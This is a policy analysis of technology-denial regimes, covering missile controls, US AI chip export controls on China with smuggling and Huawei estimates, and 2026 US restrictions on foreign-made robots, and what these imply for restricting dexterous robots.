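Supporters of the MTCR often cite Condor II, an Argentine missile that would have carried a 500-kilogram payload more than 1,000 kilometres. Argentina wanted it after losing the Falklands War in 1982, partly because France had stopped supplying missiles during the fighting. According to NTI, an American nuclear security organisation, Iraq agreed to pay for about three-quarters of the project, and Egypt joined as a middleman. More than 150 West European engineers and 20 firms supplied motors, guidance systems and launchers.

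The project depended so heavily on foreign companies that it should have been an ideal target for export controls. When the MTCR began, many of these companies came under its rules, and the United States pressed them to withdraw. In 1988 American prosecutors charged an Egyptian-born scientist, Abdelkader Helmy, with conspiring to export missile materials. Egypt left the project the following year. Argentina's president, Carlos Menem, told the United States in 1990 that he had shut the programme down, and Argentina finished dismantling it in 1993.

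The MTCR was only one reason Condor II ended, although an American official called its end "directly attributable" to the regime in September 1992, as Berta Gomez of the US Information Agency reported. Iraq stopped paying in 1989, soon after its war with Iran ended and while oil prices were low. By one estimate, Argentina would have needed $6.6 billion or more to finish the missile without its partners, and by 1989 it had inflation of 40 percent a month and had fallen behind on its foreign debt. A dummy test in 1988 revealed serious faults, and the guidance system still didn't work properly when the project ended. The United States also warned Menem that Argentina could lose American credit, then rewarded him with access to advanced technology.

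In Arms Control Today's *Looking Back*, written for the regime's twentieth anniversary, Waheguru Pal Singh Sidhu argues that denial was at most a contributing factor even in the best cases. Denial helped to stop the Condor II missile in Argentina, but Iraq, which had been paying for most of it, kept building missiles. Sidhu notes that Iraq left the project to pursue a large programme of its own, which took a war and years of UN inspections to dismantle.

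### India's cryogenic engine

The years of delay are easier to count for India's cryogenic rocket engine. A cryogenic engine burns liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen, which gives more thrust per kilogram of fuel than other common propellants and lets a rocket carry heavier satellites. Both liquids are hard to handle because they have to stay extremely cold.

In January 1991 the Indian space agency, ISRO, signed a contract worth 2.35 billion rupees with the Russian agency Glavkosmos for rocket engines and the know-how to make them, according to the Indian magazine Frontline. The United States objected under the MTCR, saying the technology could help India build intercontinental missiles, but The Space Review says such engines have very little military value. Their fuels are a poor choice for a missile that has to be kept ready for months.

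Russia gave way in 1993. FlightGlobal reported that the original deal covered two engines and the technology, while the new one covered seven engines but not the technology. ISRO started work on its own engine the same year. A 2010 launch using one failed. The first successful flight with an Indian engine came on 5 January 2014, according to a government answer to the Parliament of India (2014).

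That was almost 21 years after Russia backed out, and people at ISRO blamed the delay on being denied the technology. The Space Review's *GSLV-D5 success* (2014) argues that India should have had the engine two decades earlier. But ISRO had told Frontline in 1992 that it could develop the engine in eight years by itself, and faster with Russian help. The work therefore took about 13 years longer than ISRO had expected it to take alone.

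A rough calculation shows how much the delay attributed to denial depends on the cause of this overrun. Suppose ISRO would have forecast five years with Russian help, a figure chosen only for illustration. If the project had then kept to schedule, the engine would have flown 16 years sooner. But ISRO had forecast eight years without help and took 21. If the project with Russian help had overrun in the same proportion, it would have taken about 13 years, and denial would account for only about eight years of delay.

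Several other things slowed the project, and some might have happened even with the transfer. ISRO set up a team to study cryogenic engines in 1982, but a long period of indecision followed, according to the party weekly People's Democracy (2014). In 1994 Indian agencies arrested Nambi Narayanan, who led the engine programme, on spying charges that later proved false. The Russian engines also made an Indian one less urgent, because they powered six of the rocket's first seven flights.

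India also had something to start from. Frontline's *Russian route* reports that some drawings and data arrived before the deal collapsed, and that ISRO modelled its engine entirely on the Russian one. But ISRO's S. Ramakrishnan said that no real technology transfer had taken place and the documents were full of ambiguities (Frontline, *S. Ramakrishnan*). Soviet factories had similar trouble with stolen Western designs.

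Meanwhile, India tested a missile with a range of 3,500 to 5,000 kilometres. The controls delayed a satellite launcher by perhaps a decade but did not stop India from getting the long-range missile they were meant to prevent.

### North Korea

North Korea is the clearest failure of the MTCR. It tested its Nodong missile in 1993, and by 2017 it was testing missiles that could reach the United States. In later years the UN Security Council went well beyond the MTCR's rules by banning North Korea from buying any missile technology, and it ordered countries to inspect North Korean cargo.

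Spector attributes the failure partly to secret cooperation between North Korea and Iran, which export controls largely can't reach. Chinese companies also kept selling missile goods to countries such as North Korea, although Beijing promised in 1992, 1994, 1998 and 2000 to stop missile exports. American officials tend to think that China wants to enforce its rules but can't keep track of so many companies. China also makes most of the world's cheap robot parts, so an agreement on robots would depend on Chinese officials keeping track of even more companies.

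Still, North Korea didn't test an intercontinental missile until 30 years after the MTCR was created. North Korea is a poor country and would have been slow anyway, but the controls may have caused some of the delay.

### Why denial's effect is hard to isolate

The delays in this table are rough judgements.

| Case | What suppliers denied | How long success took | Likely delay from denial | What else slowed it |
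|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran's centrifuges | Nuclear and dual-use equipment | About 20 years to reactor-grade uranium (2006) | Probably some years | Khan's difficult design and incomplete drawings |
| Libya's centrifuges | Nuclear and dual-use equipment | Never succeeded; given up in 2003 | Unknown | Weak institutions, Khan's design |
| Condor II | European parts and expertise, American materials | Never succeeded; shut down by 1990 | Helped to end it | Debt, loss of Iraqi money, technical faults, American pressure |
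| India's cryogenic engine | Russian know-how | Almost 21 years from 1993 | Perhaps 8 to 16 years | Indecision, an arrest, a failed launch, a supply of Russian engines |
| North Korea's long-range missiles | Missile parts and technology | 30 years from the start of the MTCR | Unknown, possibly years | Poverty |

Measuring the effect of denial requires knowing how quickly the same country would have succeeded without it. No such comparison exists, because governments rarely use denial alone. The United States withheld technology from Egypt while giving it about $2 billion a year in aid, and either could explain why Egypt lost interest in missiles.

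Governments also tend to deny technology to countries that would have been slow anyway. Hymans (2013), in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, found that every dedicated nuclear weapons project launched before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average, while only three of the ten launched since then have. Supply controls could explain the change, since most date from after 1970, but so could the weaker institutions of many countries that tried later. Hymans uses the pattern to argue that technical difficulty doesn't decide the outcome, since failures increased as the technology became easier.

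Denial can also make a country more determined to build the technology itself. India's government justified its missile programme partly as protection against embargoes. Sidhu writes that even strong supporters of the MTCR accept that it didn't significantly slow the programmes of India, Iran, Israel, North Korea or Pakistan, and that it may have revived flagging support for them at home. If so, the extra money and effort that denial provoked offset some of the delay it caused.

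Tables of known programmes are just as likely to understate the controls' effect, because they omit governments that considered the cost of getting around the controls and never started a programme. These cases may be the controls' greatest successes, and there is no good way to count them.

### Countries that chose not to build weapons

Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, so at least 11 of the 20 countries that had centrifuges in Kemp's history do not. Italy and Sweden, for example, developed centrifuges but built no nuclear weapons. Supply controls can't explain their restraint, because they already had the centrifuges.

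Kemp thinks most such countries are content to know they could build a weapon if they needed one. They face no serious threat, and they would lose more from damaged trade and alliances than they would gain from a bomb. Many also believe a responsible country shouldn't have one. He therefore wants governments to put more effort into easing the security fears and desire for status that make countries want nuclear weapons. Outside pressure can also reduce demand. In the 1970s, South Korea sought a plant to extract plutonium, the other main bomb material, but backed down after the United States cast doubt on its promise to protect the country militarily.

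Peter Jenkins notes in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, a reply to Kemp, that American nuclear experts have argued since 1945 over whether to restrict supply or reduce demand. Each approach can make the other more effective. Spector admits that outside events, such as new leaders or the Soviet collapse, assisted virtually all of the MTCR's successes, but he argues that the MTCR let diplomats take advantage of them. That seems right for Argentina, where Menem was short of money and wanted better relations with Washington, and the MTCR gave Washington something specific to ask for.

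Demand for robots would work against a restriction. A country with no serious enemies loses very little by going without nuclear weapons, but it would lose a lot by going without dexterous robots, especially if its workforce was shrinking. Kemp hopes that a stigma like the one against chemical weapons could make leaders ashamed to seek nuclear ones. People are unlikely to attach that stigma to a robot that helps their parents out of bed, at least until robots have done something terrible, and a restriction adopted then would be late.

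## Denying AI chips to China since 2022

Since October 2022 the United States has tried to keep the best AI chips, and the machines that make them, out of China. China is a harder target than Argentina or Libya was, because it has money, engineers and a chip industry of its own. But few technologies are as easy to deny as advanced chips, so if controls fail for chips, they would probably fail for robot hands too.

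### Why chips are easier to deny

Besides TSMC, Nvidia and ASML, the AI chip industry depends on a few memory makers. An AI processor sits idle when data arrives too slowly, so manufacturers put high-bandwidth memory (HBM) right beside it. HBM is a stack of memory chips with thousands of connections to the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all HBM.

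American law applies to most of these companies. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States can require a licence for goods made abroad if the maker used American technology, software or equipment. In 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, used this rule to stop foreign factories from making chips for the Chinese electronics company Huawei. BIS can often act alone, without the unanimous consent that CoCom required, but it still had to negotiate with Japan and the Netherlands over chipmaking machines.

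The Dutch government doesn't let China have ASML's most advanced machines, which print with extreme ultraviolet light. *Balancing the Ledger*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that this should in principle prevent China from making the most advanced generations of chips. Chinese factories can print fairly fine circuits with older machines by going over the same layer several times, but this is slower and spoils more chips.

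### The first rules and Nvidia's answers

The October 2022 controls covered advanced AI chips, computers that contain them and equipment for making them, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). A chip needed a licence if it had a processing score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The score is the number of operations per second, in trillions, times the number of bits in each number the chip handles. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, with a score of about 5,000 and links that ran at exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

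Nvidia slowed the links between chips to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the result in China as the A800. It did the same to its newer H100 and called the modified version the H800, which the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its language model. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) lists these chips next to the rules that prompted them. Slower links make it harder for many chips to work together on one large model, but each chip still calculates at full speed.

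BIS took a year to respond. In October 2023 it dropped the condition about links and added a limit on performance density, the processing score divided by the area of silicon, so that a company couldn't get under the threshold by selling several small chips instead of a big one. These changes blocked the A800 and H800. Nvidia then brought out the H20, which does only about 15 percent as many calculations per second as an H100 but has very fast memory. This makes it poor for training models but quite good for inference, which is running a trained model.

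In December 2024 BIS restricted HBM itself, along with more chipmaking tools, as CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* explains. It also added 140 organisations to the Entity List, a list of foreign organisations that suppliers need a licence to deal with. Companies can get around such a list by reorganising. Huawei sold its Honor business to a government-backed consortium in 2020, reportedly with some of its research teams, and Honor went back to buying American technology. Huawei also got TSMC to make its Ascend AI chips by having other design firms place the orders.

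The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) was meant to close this gap by setting out what chip factories must check about their customers. Also in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for chip exports to most of the world to stop China from getting chips through other countries. The Trump administration announced in May that it wouldn't enforce the rule.

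### Selling the H20 and H200 after all

In April 2025 the American government began requiring a licence to export the H20 to China, which in practice stopped sales. In July it agreed to grant licences, and in August it required Nvidia to hand over 15 percent of the proceeds in return. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the Constitution bars taxes on exports and that a statute bars BIS from charging for licences. Chinese regulators then raised security concerns about the H20, and China restricted imports of it.

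China had leverage through its exports of rare earth magnets. In May 2025 BIS told makers of chip-design software that they needed licences to sell to China. It withdrew the requirement in July, after China agreed to resume licensing magnet exports to American companies. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also described the renewed Nvidia sales as necessary to get the magnets.

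The next reversal involved a much stronger chip, the H200, which calculates as fast as an H100 and has more memory, although it's two generations behind Nvidia's best. President Trump said in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers, and in January 2026 BIS began reviewing applications case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), sales to China couldn't exceed half of Nvidia's sales to American customers for domestic use, a laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and the government collected a 25 percent tariff as they passed through the country. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

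Most of the restriction then came from Beijing. H200 deliveries were still negligible in July (Li 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). The first chips arrived in August, but buyers had to keep most of their allowances outside the mainland. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, put each buyer's allowance at up to 100,000 chips. By November several large internet companies had about 10,000 each, while around 600,000 sat in Hong Kong because Beijing wouldn't let them in, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China and gave no reason.

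### The rule on rented chips

Chinese companies had meanwhile been renting chips in other countries. BIS had advised that this was legal, because a data centre that sells computing power doesn't ship anything to the customer. But in November 2026 BIS issued a rule that requires a supplier to get a licence for advanced chips if it knows that a data centre, anywhere in the world, will give companies headquartered in China access to more than 12 million points of processing performance. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 750 H100s.

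The rule also applies to chips already installed in data centres. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), operators that serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. Exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences, with an exception for American companies that report their shipments. The rule finally repeals the Diffusion Rule as well.

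The remote-access rule may not survive a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had lobbied for a law giving it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it lacked that authority. China has promised countermeasures, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). The rule is too new for anyone to have measured its effect.

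### How many chips smugglers moved

The most careful estimate of smuggling comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which measures computing power in H100-equivalents (the processing power of one H100). Epoch AI first added up the cases alleged in indictments and press investigations, which total about 282,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. In the largest case, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware through a front company, though they explicitly allege only that $510 million of it reached China.

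The total depends heavily on how much smuggling went undetected. Epoch AI guesses that investigators and journalists detect around 25 percent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but it allows anything from 10 to 80 percent. Taken at face value, 282,000 detected units would imply a total of about 350,000 if 80 percent were detected and 2.8 million if 10 percent were. Epoch AI lowers these figures because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived.

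It then made a second estimate by multiplying the number of black-market sellers in China by how much each seems to sell. The two methods gave central estimates of 530,000 and 700,000. The combined estimate was 660,000, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That combined figure would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China at the end of 2025.

Two other estimates are similar. CNAS (2025), another Washington think tank, estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk put the total through 2025 at 452,000 H100-equivalents. Their agreement is only limited evidence that they are right, since ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI's second method borrows from the CNAS model. Trade statistics are more independent evidence. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025,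 but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

Smuggled chips sell for more than the manufacturer charges. One broker's customers paid about $230 million for 4,800 chips that cost $180 million from the manufacturer, and another broker's customers paid $103 million for $50 million worth. Buyers wouldn't have paid these markups if they could easily have bought enough chips legally, so the controls made computing power scarcer in China even though smugglers got some chips through.

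### What Huawei can make

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips, and its output has grown quickly. It reportedly made 200,000 Ascend chips in 2024, when about a million Nvidia chips entered China legally, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. Huawei expected $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to a Financial Times report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026).

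But much of this output depends on foreign parts. People who took apart Huawei's best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, found processors from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei had stockpiled both. Epoch AI worked out how many chips each source of memory could support in 2026:

| Chip | Estimated number in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory that isn't HBM, probably Chinese |
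| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | HBM from stockpiles or smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Only about one chip in six has Chinese HBM, and Epoch AI expects the stockpiles to run out in 2026. These figures come from a model rather than a count, although the total matches what the Wall Street Journal reported Huawei was planning.

The chips are also much weaker than Nvidia's. The 950DT does about half as many 8-bit calculations per second as the H100, which came out in 2022. Nvidia's B300 is nearly seven times as fast as the 950 in the low-precision arithmetic that newer models use. Because Huawei's chips are both fewer and weaker, they add up to 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million.

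The gap is smaller per dollar. If a 950DT costs $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, a B300 offers about 3.4 times as many calculations per dollar but no more memory bandwidth, which often matters more for inference. Huawei also connects 384 chips into one system to make up for the weakness of each, though the system uses a lot of electricity.

Chinese factories will struggle to improve the chips without ASML's best machines. SMIC, China's main chip manufacturer, fits about half as many transistors into a square millimetre as TSMC. *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* (Heffernan, 2026) cites a CNAS estimate that only 26 percent of the chips from SMIC's comparable process work, compared with 90 percent at TSMC. Epoch AI expects Huawei to stay three or four years behind Nvidia until at least 2030. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, its output would stay around 1 percent of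 Nvidia's through 2028. If it also had ten times as much smuggled HBM as Chinese suppliers provided, its output would still reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's in 2028.

### China's share of the world's computing power

Epoch AI estimates from customs records and production data that 72 percent of the AI computing power supplied since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China made itself. The American share was between 60 and 63 percent a year in 2022–2024 and rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays the figures. China got 18 percent of the chips by number, but they were weaker on average.

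These figures count chips by location, so they leave out those that Chinese companies rent abroad. One ChinaTalk analyst counted chips, including rented ones, and estimated that China can use 2.7 million H100-equivalents. Another, in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, counted workloads and got 2.8 million. The second estimate is a weak check on the first because it relies on a guess that 20 percent of China's chips are working at any moment. It would be 1.9 million at 30 percent and 5.6 million at 10 percent.

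New AI computing capacity worldwide doubles about every nine months, according to Epoch AI. If total capacity in both countries grew at that rate, a sevenfold gap would put China about 25 months behind (9 × log₂ 7 ≈ 25).

The controls shouldn't get all the credit for this. Goldman Sachs projections cited in *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) put 2026 spending on AI infrastructure and other capital projects at about $764 billion for large American technology companies and $102 billion for the largest Chinese ones. This gap is also about seven to one, so money alone might explain most of the difference in chips. But Chinese companies may be spending less because they can't buy the chips they want. Nobody has a good estimate of how many chips China would have bought without the controls.

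### The gap between models

Chinese AI models are much closer to American ones than the chip figures suggest. In May 2026 Epoch AI put open models, which anyone can download, about four months behind closed ones. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, put two Chinese open models four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. Epoch AI's estimate was for open models in general, not all of which are Chinese, and the institute tested only two models in one field. Neither measured the effect of the export controls.

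The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that a 16-fold American advantage in training compute should give a lead of about 13 months, Heffernan reports. The institute thinks Chinese developers recover roughly half of that through distillation from American models, which leaves about six and a half months. The estimate is plausible, but it assumes a particular relationship between computing power and ability. American critics accused the Chinese company Moonshot of distillation and of using restricted chips in Thailand to train Kimi K3, one of the strongest open models. China's embassy called the accusations entirely unfounded.

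A small gap between models doesn't prove that the controls failed, since there might have been no gap without them. But it shows that a country can stay within months of the leader while its hardware is years behind, because researchers publish their methods and a model's answers can help train competing models. This is worrying for anyone concerned mainly with dangerous capabilities, since one strong model is enough to pose a danger.

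### Fewer chips now or a stronger rival later

Supporters of the controls argue that even if a Chinese company trains an excellent model, it won't have enough chips to run it for hundreds of millions of users or thousands of research agents. Chris McGuire, who helped develop export control policy at the White House and the State Department, argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that Huawei can't catch Nvidia and that the controls should stay. In testimony to Congress, McGuire (2025) called controls on chips and chipmaking equipment one of the most powerful tools American policymakers have.

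DeepSeek's experience supports him. According to SemiAnalysis, Huawei's chips delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model, and providers still ran its models mostly on Western hardware. SemiAnalysis also describes how Chinese developers got more out of their limited supply of chips by serving more requests at once and splitting inference between different machines.

Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, was the best-known advocate of the opposite view, that keeping American chipmakers out of China benefits their Chinese competitors. Kessler defended the H200 sales similarly, saying they would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Nvidia stood to profit, but the argument has some merit. Customers who can't buy from Nvidia give Huawei revenue and a reason to improve its software, one of its main weaknesses.

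The Institute for Progress replies that Huawei can't produce enough chips to replace Nvidia's, and that Beijing creates demand for Huawei's chips whatever Washington does. The H200 episode supports the second point. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong had nearly as much computing power as all the chips smuggled through 2025, by Epoch AI's central estimate, and about two-thirds as much as Huawei's expected output for 2026. Beijing kept them out while its own companies were short of chips. It also set the goal of a world-leading chip industry in 2014, eight years before the main controls.

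Even so, the episode isn't a clean test, because by 2026 China had been through three years of tightening rules, and Washington had just cut off the H20 and then allowed it again. A government that would have been happy to keep buying in 2021 might well refuse to depend on such a supplier. The controls could have created China's determination to avoid American chips, which now makes lifting the controls useless.

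Huawei's output in 2027 and 2028 should provide better evidence. If it stalls once the foreign memory is gone, the controls on HBM and chipmaking tools are limiting China much as McGuire says. If it keeps doubling on Chinese memory, substitution is happening faster than Epoch AI expects. Investment records could also help by showing whether Chinese spending on lithography and memory rose after each new rule or was already rising. The quantity argument currently looks stronger for the next few years. The substitution argument could still be right about the 2030s, since Chinese factories would keep any tools and skills they developed under pressure.

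### What carries over to robots

The controls on chips have held up partly because China can't replace ASML's machines. Makers of robot hands don't depend on any one supplier in that way, so a restriction on hands would face a capable Chinese industry from the start. Supporters of chip controls fear roughly the same situation for chips in the 2030s.

Smuggling would also matter more under robotics controls than it has under chip controls. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved about 466,000 AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, but the United States still kept a large lead in computing power. The same number of smuggled robot hands would equip 233,000 two-handed robots, enough to staff many factories and data centres.

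Regulators would also find it harder to keep up with makers of robotic hands than with Nvidia. BIS took a year to block the A800, even though it had only one main company to watch. China could also respond to a restriction by withholding magnets, as it did in 2025.

Controls on AI chips could in theory also slow robotics, by making it harder to train the models that run robots. But these models are small, and a Chinese company can still use about 750 H100s in a foreign data centre without anyone needing a licence under the November rule. At 40 percent of their peak speed, those chips would take about three weeks to do the 5.8 × 10²³ operations that trained Nvidia's GR00T N1.5.

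## Robot restrictions adopted and proposed by late 2026

On 28 July 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which authorises devices that use radio, added foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List of equipment that the government considers a threat to national security. Companies now need an exemption to bring most new models of foreign mobile robots to the American market. The restriction doesn't limit dexterity, so an American company can still build a humanoid from American parts with the best hands it can make.

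Most other measures that the United States and China have adopted or considered also concern who makes robots rather than what robots can do. The main exception is a set of proposals from RAND that address the concern that hostile AI systems could take control of robots.

### How the FCC blocks a robot

The FCC's authority comes from a 2019 law on the security of communications networks. The Covered List began in March 2021 with Chinese companies such as Huawei. In December 2025 the FCC started adding whole categories of foreign-made products, beginning with drones. It can't choose these categories itself. According to its notice (FCC, 2026), a group of government agencies sent it a formal finding about robots on 27 July, and the law then required it to update the list.

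Most electronic devices need FCC authorisation before anyone can import, market or sell them in the United States, and equipment on the Covered List can't get it. According to an FCC fact sheet (2026), this blocks only new models. Companies can keep importing and selling models the FCC had already authorised, and owners can keep using them. The listing doesn't affect federal government purchases.

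The agencies gave two reasons. Dependence on foreign robots could let a supplier disrupt the American economy, and a foreign government or hacker could use connected robots to spy on people or take control of the machines. The National Law Review's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) says the finding cites a past incident in which someone gained remote access to thousands of foreign-made robots in American homes, reportedly as many as 7,000.

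Mondaq's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices To The Covered List* (2026) gives the full definition of an advanced robotic device. The robot must be able to move along the ground and operate at a distance from the person in charge of it. It must weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg), including any docking station. It must also have a sensor that perceives its surroundings, a network connection of at least 200 kilobits per second, and software that controls its movement, data collection or remote operation. The table shows how this definition applies to some foreign-made machines.

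| New foreign-made machine | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid with dexterous hands | Yes | It moves and has a network connection |
| Arm on a wheeled base | Yes | Same |
| Robot vacuum cleaner over 4.4 pounds | Yes | Same |
| Dexterous hand sold by itself | Apparently not | It can't move along the ground |
| Fixed factory arm with the same hand | No | The definition excludes stationary industrial robots |
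| Prosthetic hand | No | The definition excludes medical devices |

The rule therefore doesn't cover the technology that Lee's commenter wanted to ban. A Chinese company can sell an American factory its best robot hand for use on a fixed arm, but it needs an exemption to sell a new vacuum cleaner. The rule also doesn't cover robots with no network connection, which makes sense if the aim is to prevent spying, since they can't send their recordings to anyone.

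The rule applies to robots from allied countries as well as from China. A robot counts as domestic only if it is made in the United States and American parts account for more than 65 percent of the total cost of its parts, a threshold that rises to 75 percent in 2029. Cleary Trade Watch (2026), a law firm's blog, points out that a robot assembled in the United States from foreign parts could still count as foreign.

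American humanoid makers may often have this problem. Based on Gavekal's estimate of actuator costs, a company that imports all its actuators can't exceed 60 percent American content, even if every other part is American. The rule would then block the company's next model, although the government wants to help companies like it.

### Exemptions and later changes

A maker can ask the Pentagon for a "conditional approval", which takes its robot off the list. The maker must disclose its owners, factories and suppliers and submit a plan with dates for moving production to the United States. On 9 September, the FCC (2026) announced the first approval for robots, which went to the Swedish company Husqvarna for four models of robotic lawn mower.

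By 26 October six more companies had approvals, according to Steptoe's *FCC Announces Further Covered List Conditional Approvals* (2026), an article from a law firm that helps companies apply. None of the seven approved companies were Chinese. Four were American, so the rule applied to domestic firms too. Five of the seven made lawn mowers, floor cleaners or vehicles that carry goods around factories and warehouses. One South Korean company got approval for its entire class of guided vehicles, so the Pentagon doesn't always insist on checking each model.

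Steptoe's *FCC Moves Full Speed Ahead On Covered List, Reports Conditional Approvals Granted* (2026) reports that the average review fell from 40 days to 24 in the autumn. By late November, 71 companies had approvals for drones, routers, power inverters or robots, and the FCC said they had promised $4.4 billion of investment and 4,700 American jobs. The total doesn't show how much of the money would go into robots. Companies have a reason to keep these promises, because the government can withdraw an approval if the maker abandons its plan. The National Law Review's *FCC Exempts Drones, Robots and Inverters* (2026) calls the arrangement an "industrial-policy bargain", which seems accurate.

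An FCC waiver also lets makers of robots that were already on sale keep sending certain software updates until at least January 2029, according to Mintz's *White House Issues Proclamation On Robotics* (2026). Without updates, known security flaws would go unfixed. But a foreign maker that can update a robot can also change what it does, so part of the danger that the agencies cited remains.

The Legal 500's *Covered List Roundup* (2026) reports that in early November the FCC allowed hardware changes to a previously authorised robot for the first time. The Vanguard USA's *Trump picks trade talks over tariffs on robotics imports* (2026) mentions a one-year waiver that lets Intel keep using and servicing certain guided vehicles in its American chip factories, which is probably the same decision. For anyone worried about self-sufficient AI, chip factories are among the most important places to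 keep dependent on people. The government made the exception because it wants the factories to keep running, and it would face the same pressure under a restriction meant to reduce AI risk.

The FCC has also tightened some rules. Since 13 October it has refused to authorise certain products that contain processing chips from companies named on the Covered List, whoever makes the finished product. It soon blocked two products with chips from a Huawei subsidiary. But the list's robot entry names a place of production and no companies, so it doesn't trigger the same restriction on chips from Chinese robot companies.

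### Bills, tariffs and export controls

Congress has focused on what the government buys. The Guarding Unregulated AI Robots from Deployment Act, or GUARD Act, would only stop the Pentagon from buying humanoid robots produced by foreign adversaries, including China. It exempts assistive medical devices and industrial robots permanently installed in factories. The House of Representatives passed it on 22 July 2026 as section 163 of H.R. 8800, the annual defence bill, which then still needed Senate approval. Cleary Trade Watch expects the ban to have little practical effect because other rules already restrict what the Pentagon can buy.

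A separate bill, the American Security Robotics Act, would apply a similar ban to federal agencies in general and cover other ground robots as well as humanoids. Together the two bills would cover some of the federal purchases that the FCC exempted. They wouldn't prevent anyone from developing robots, and agencies could still buy them from American or allied companies.

Tariffs could have a much larger effect. On 28 October President Trump accepted a Commerce Department finding that imports of robots and industrial machinery threaten national security. He ordered talks with other governments and a progress report within 180 days, by about 26 April 2027. He didn't impose tariffs, but he can still choose tariffs or quotas later.

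The Commerce Department's investigation covered not only mobile robots but also machine tools that cut and weld, industrial ovens and stamping presses, according to *Trump says imported robotics pose national security risks*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The department found that the United States relies on imports for most types of robots and industrial machinery. A tariff would therefore raise the cost of the equipment American companies need to build their own robots. It could slow American robotics for several years before new domestic suppliers made up for it, if they ever did.

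All these measures keep robots out of a market. Export controls would instead try to keep technology from China. Cheung recommended such controls on robot parts and AI chips in 2025. In its *Memorandum for President Trump on a National Robotics Strategy*, the Special Competitive Studies Program, an American think tank, calls on the Commerce Department to use its powers over technology supply chains to stop Chinese firms from dominating robotics. Export controls come closer to slowing robot development, but only in China, and their supporters want American development to go faster.

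### Chinese robots and Chinese magnets

Companies shipped only about 15,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025. At least two-thirds came from China, where Unitree and AGIBOT shipped over 5,000 each. The FCC listing limits what these two companies can sell in the United States, but not elsewhere. Losing American customers is unlikely to slow Chinese robotics much unless those customers provide a large part of the companies' income.

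Drones give some idea of how the listing could affect imports. After the FCC listed DJI, China's leading drone maker, Chinese exports of civilian drones to the United States fell by 60 to 70 percent from a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Foreign-made robot vacuums caught up in FCC robot ban*. Exports fell even though already authorised models remained legal to sell. The drop doesn't show whether American companies filled the gap, or whether the world ended up with fewer drones.

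A Chinese restriction affects robot makers more directly. In April 2025, during a tariff dispute with the United States, China began requiring licences to export seven rare-earth elements and magnets containing them. The seven include dysprosium and terbium, which help neodymium magnets keep their magnetism when hot. Many small, powerful robot motors need these magnets because the motors produce a lot of heat.

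Later that month Elon Musk told investors that the controls had affected production of Tesla's Optimus humanoid, and that China wanted assurances that the magnets wouldn't be used for military purposes. He gave no figure for the delay, and Tesla had other reasons to be late, so his statement is good evidence that the controls caused trouble but weak evidence of how much.

The controls affected robot makers by making them wait for permission to buy magnets of a particular shape and grade. Magnets were not physically scarce. At Cheung's figure of 4.5 kg per robot, all 15,000 humanoids of 2025 would have contained about 68 tonnes of magnets. China produced roughly 64,000 tonnes of high-performance magnets in 2022, about a thousand times as much.

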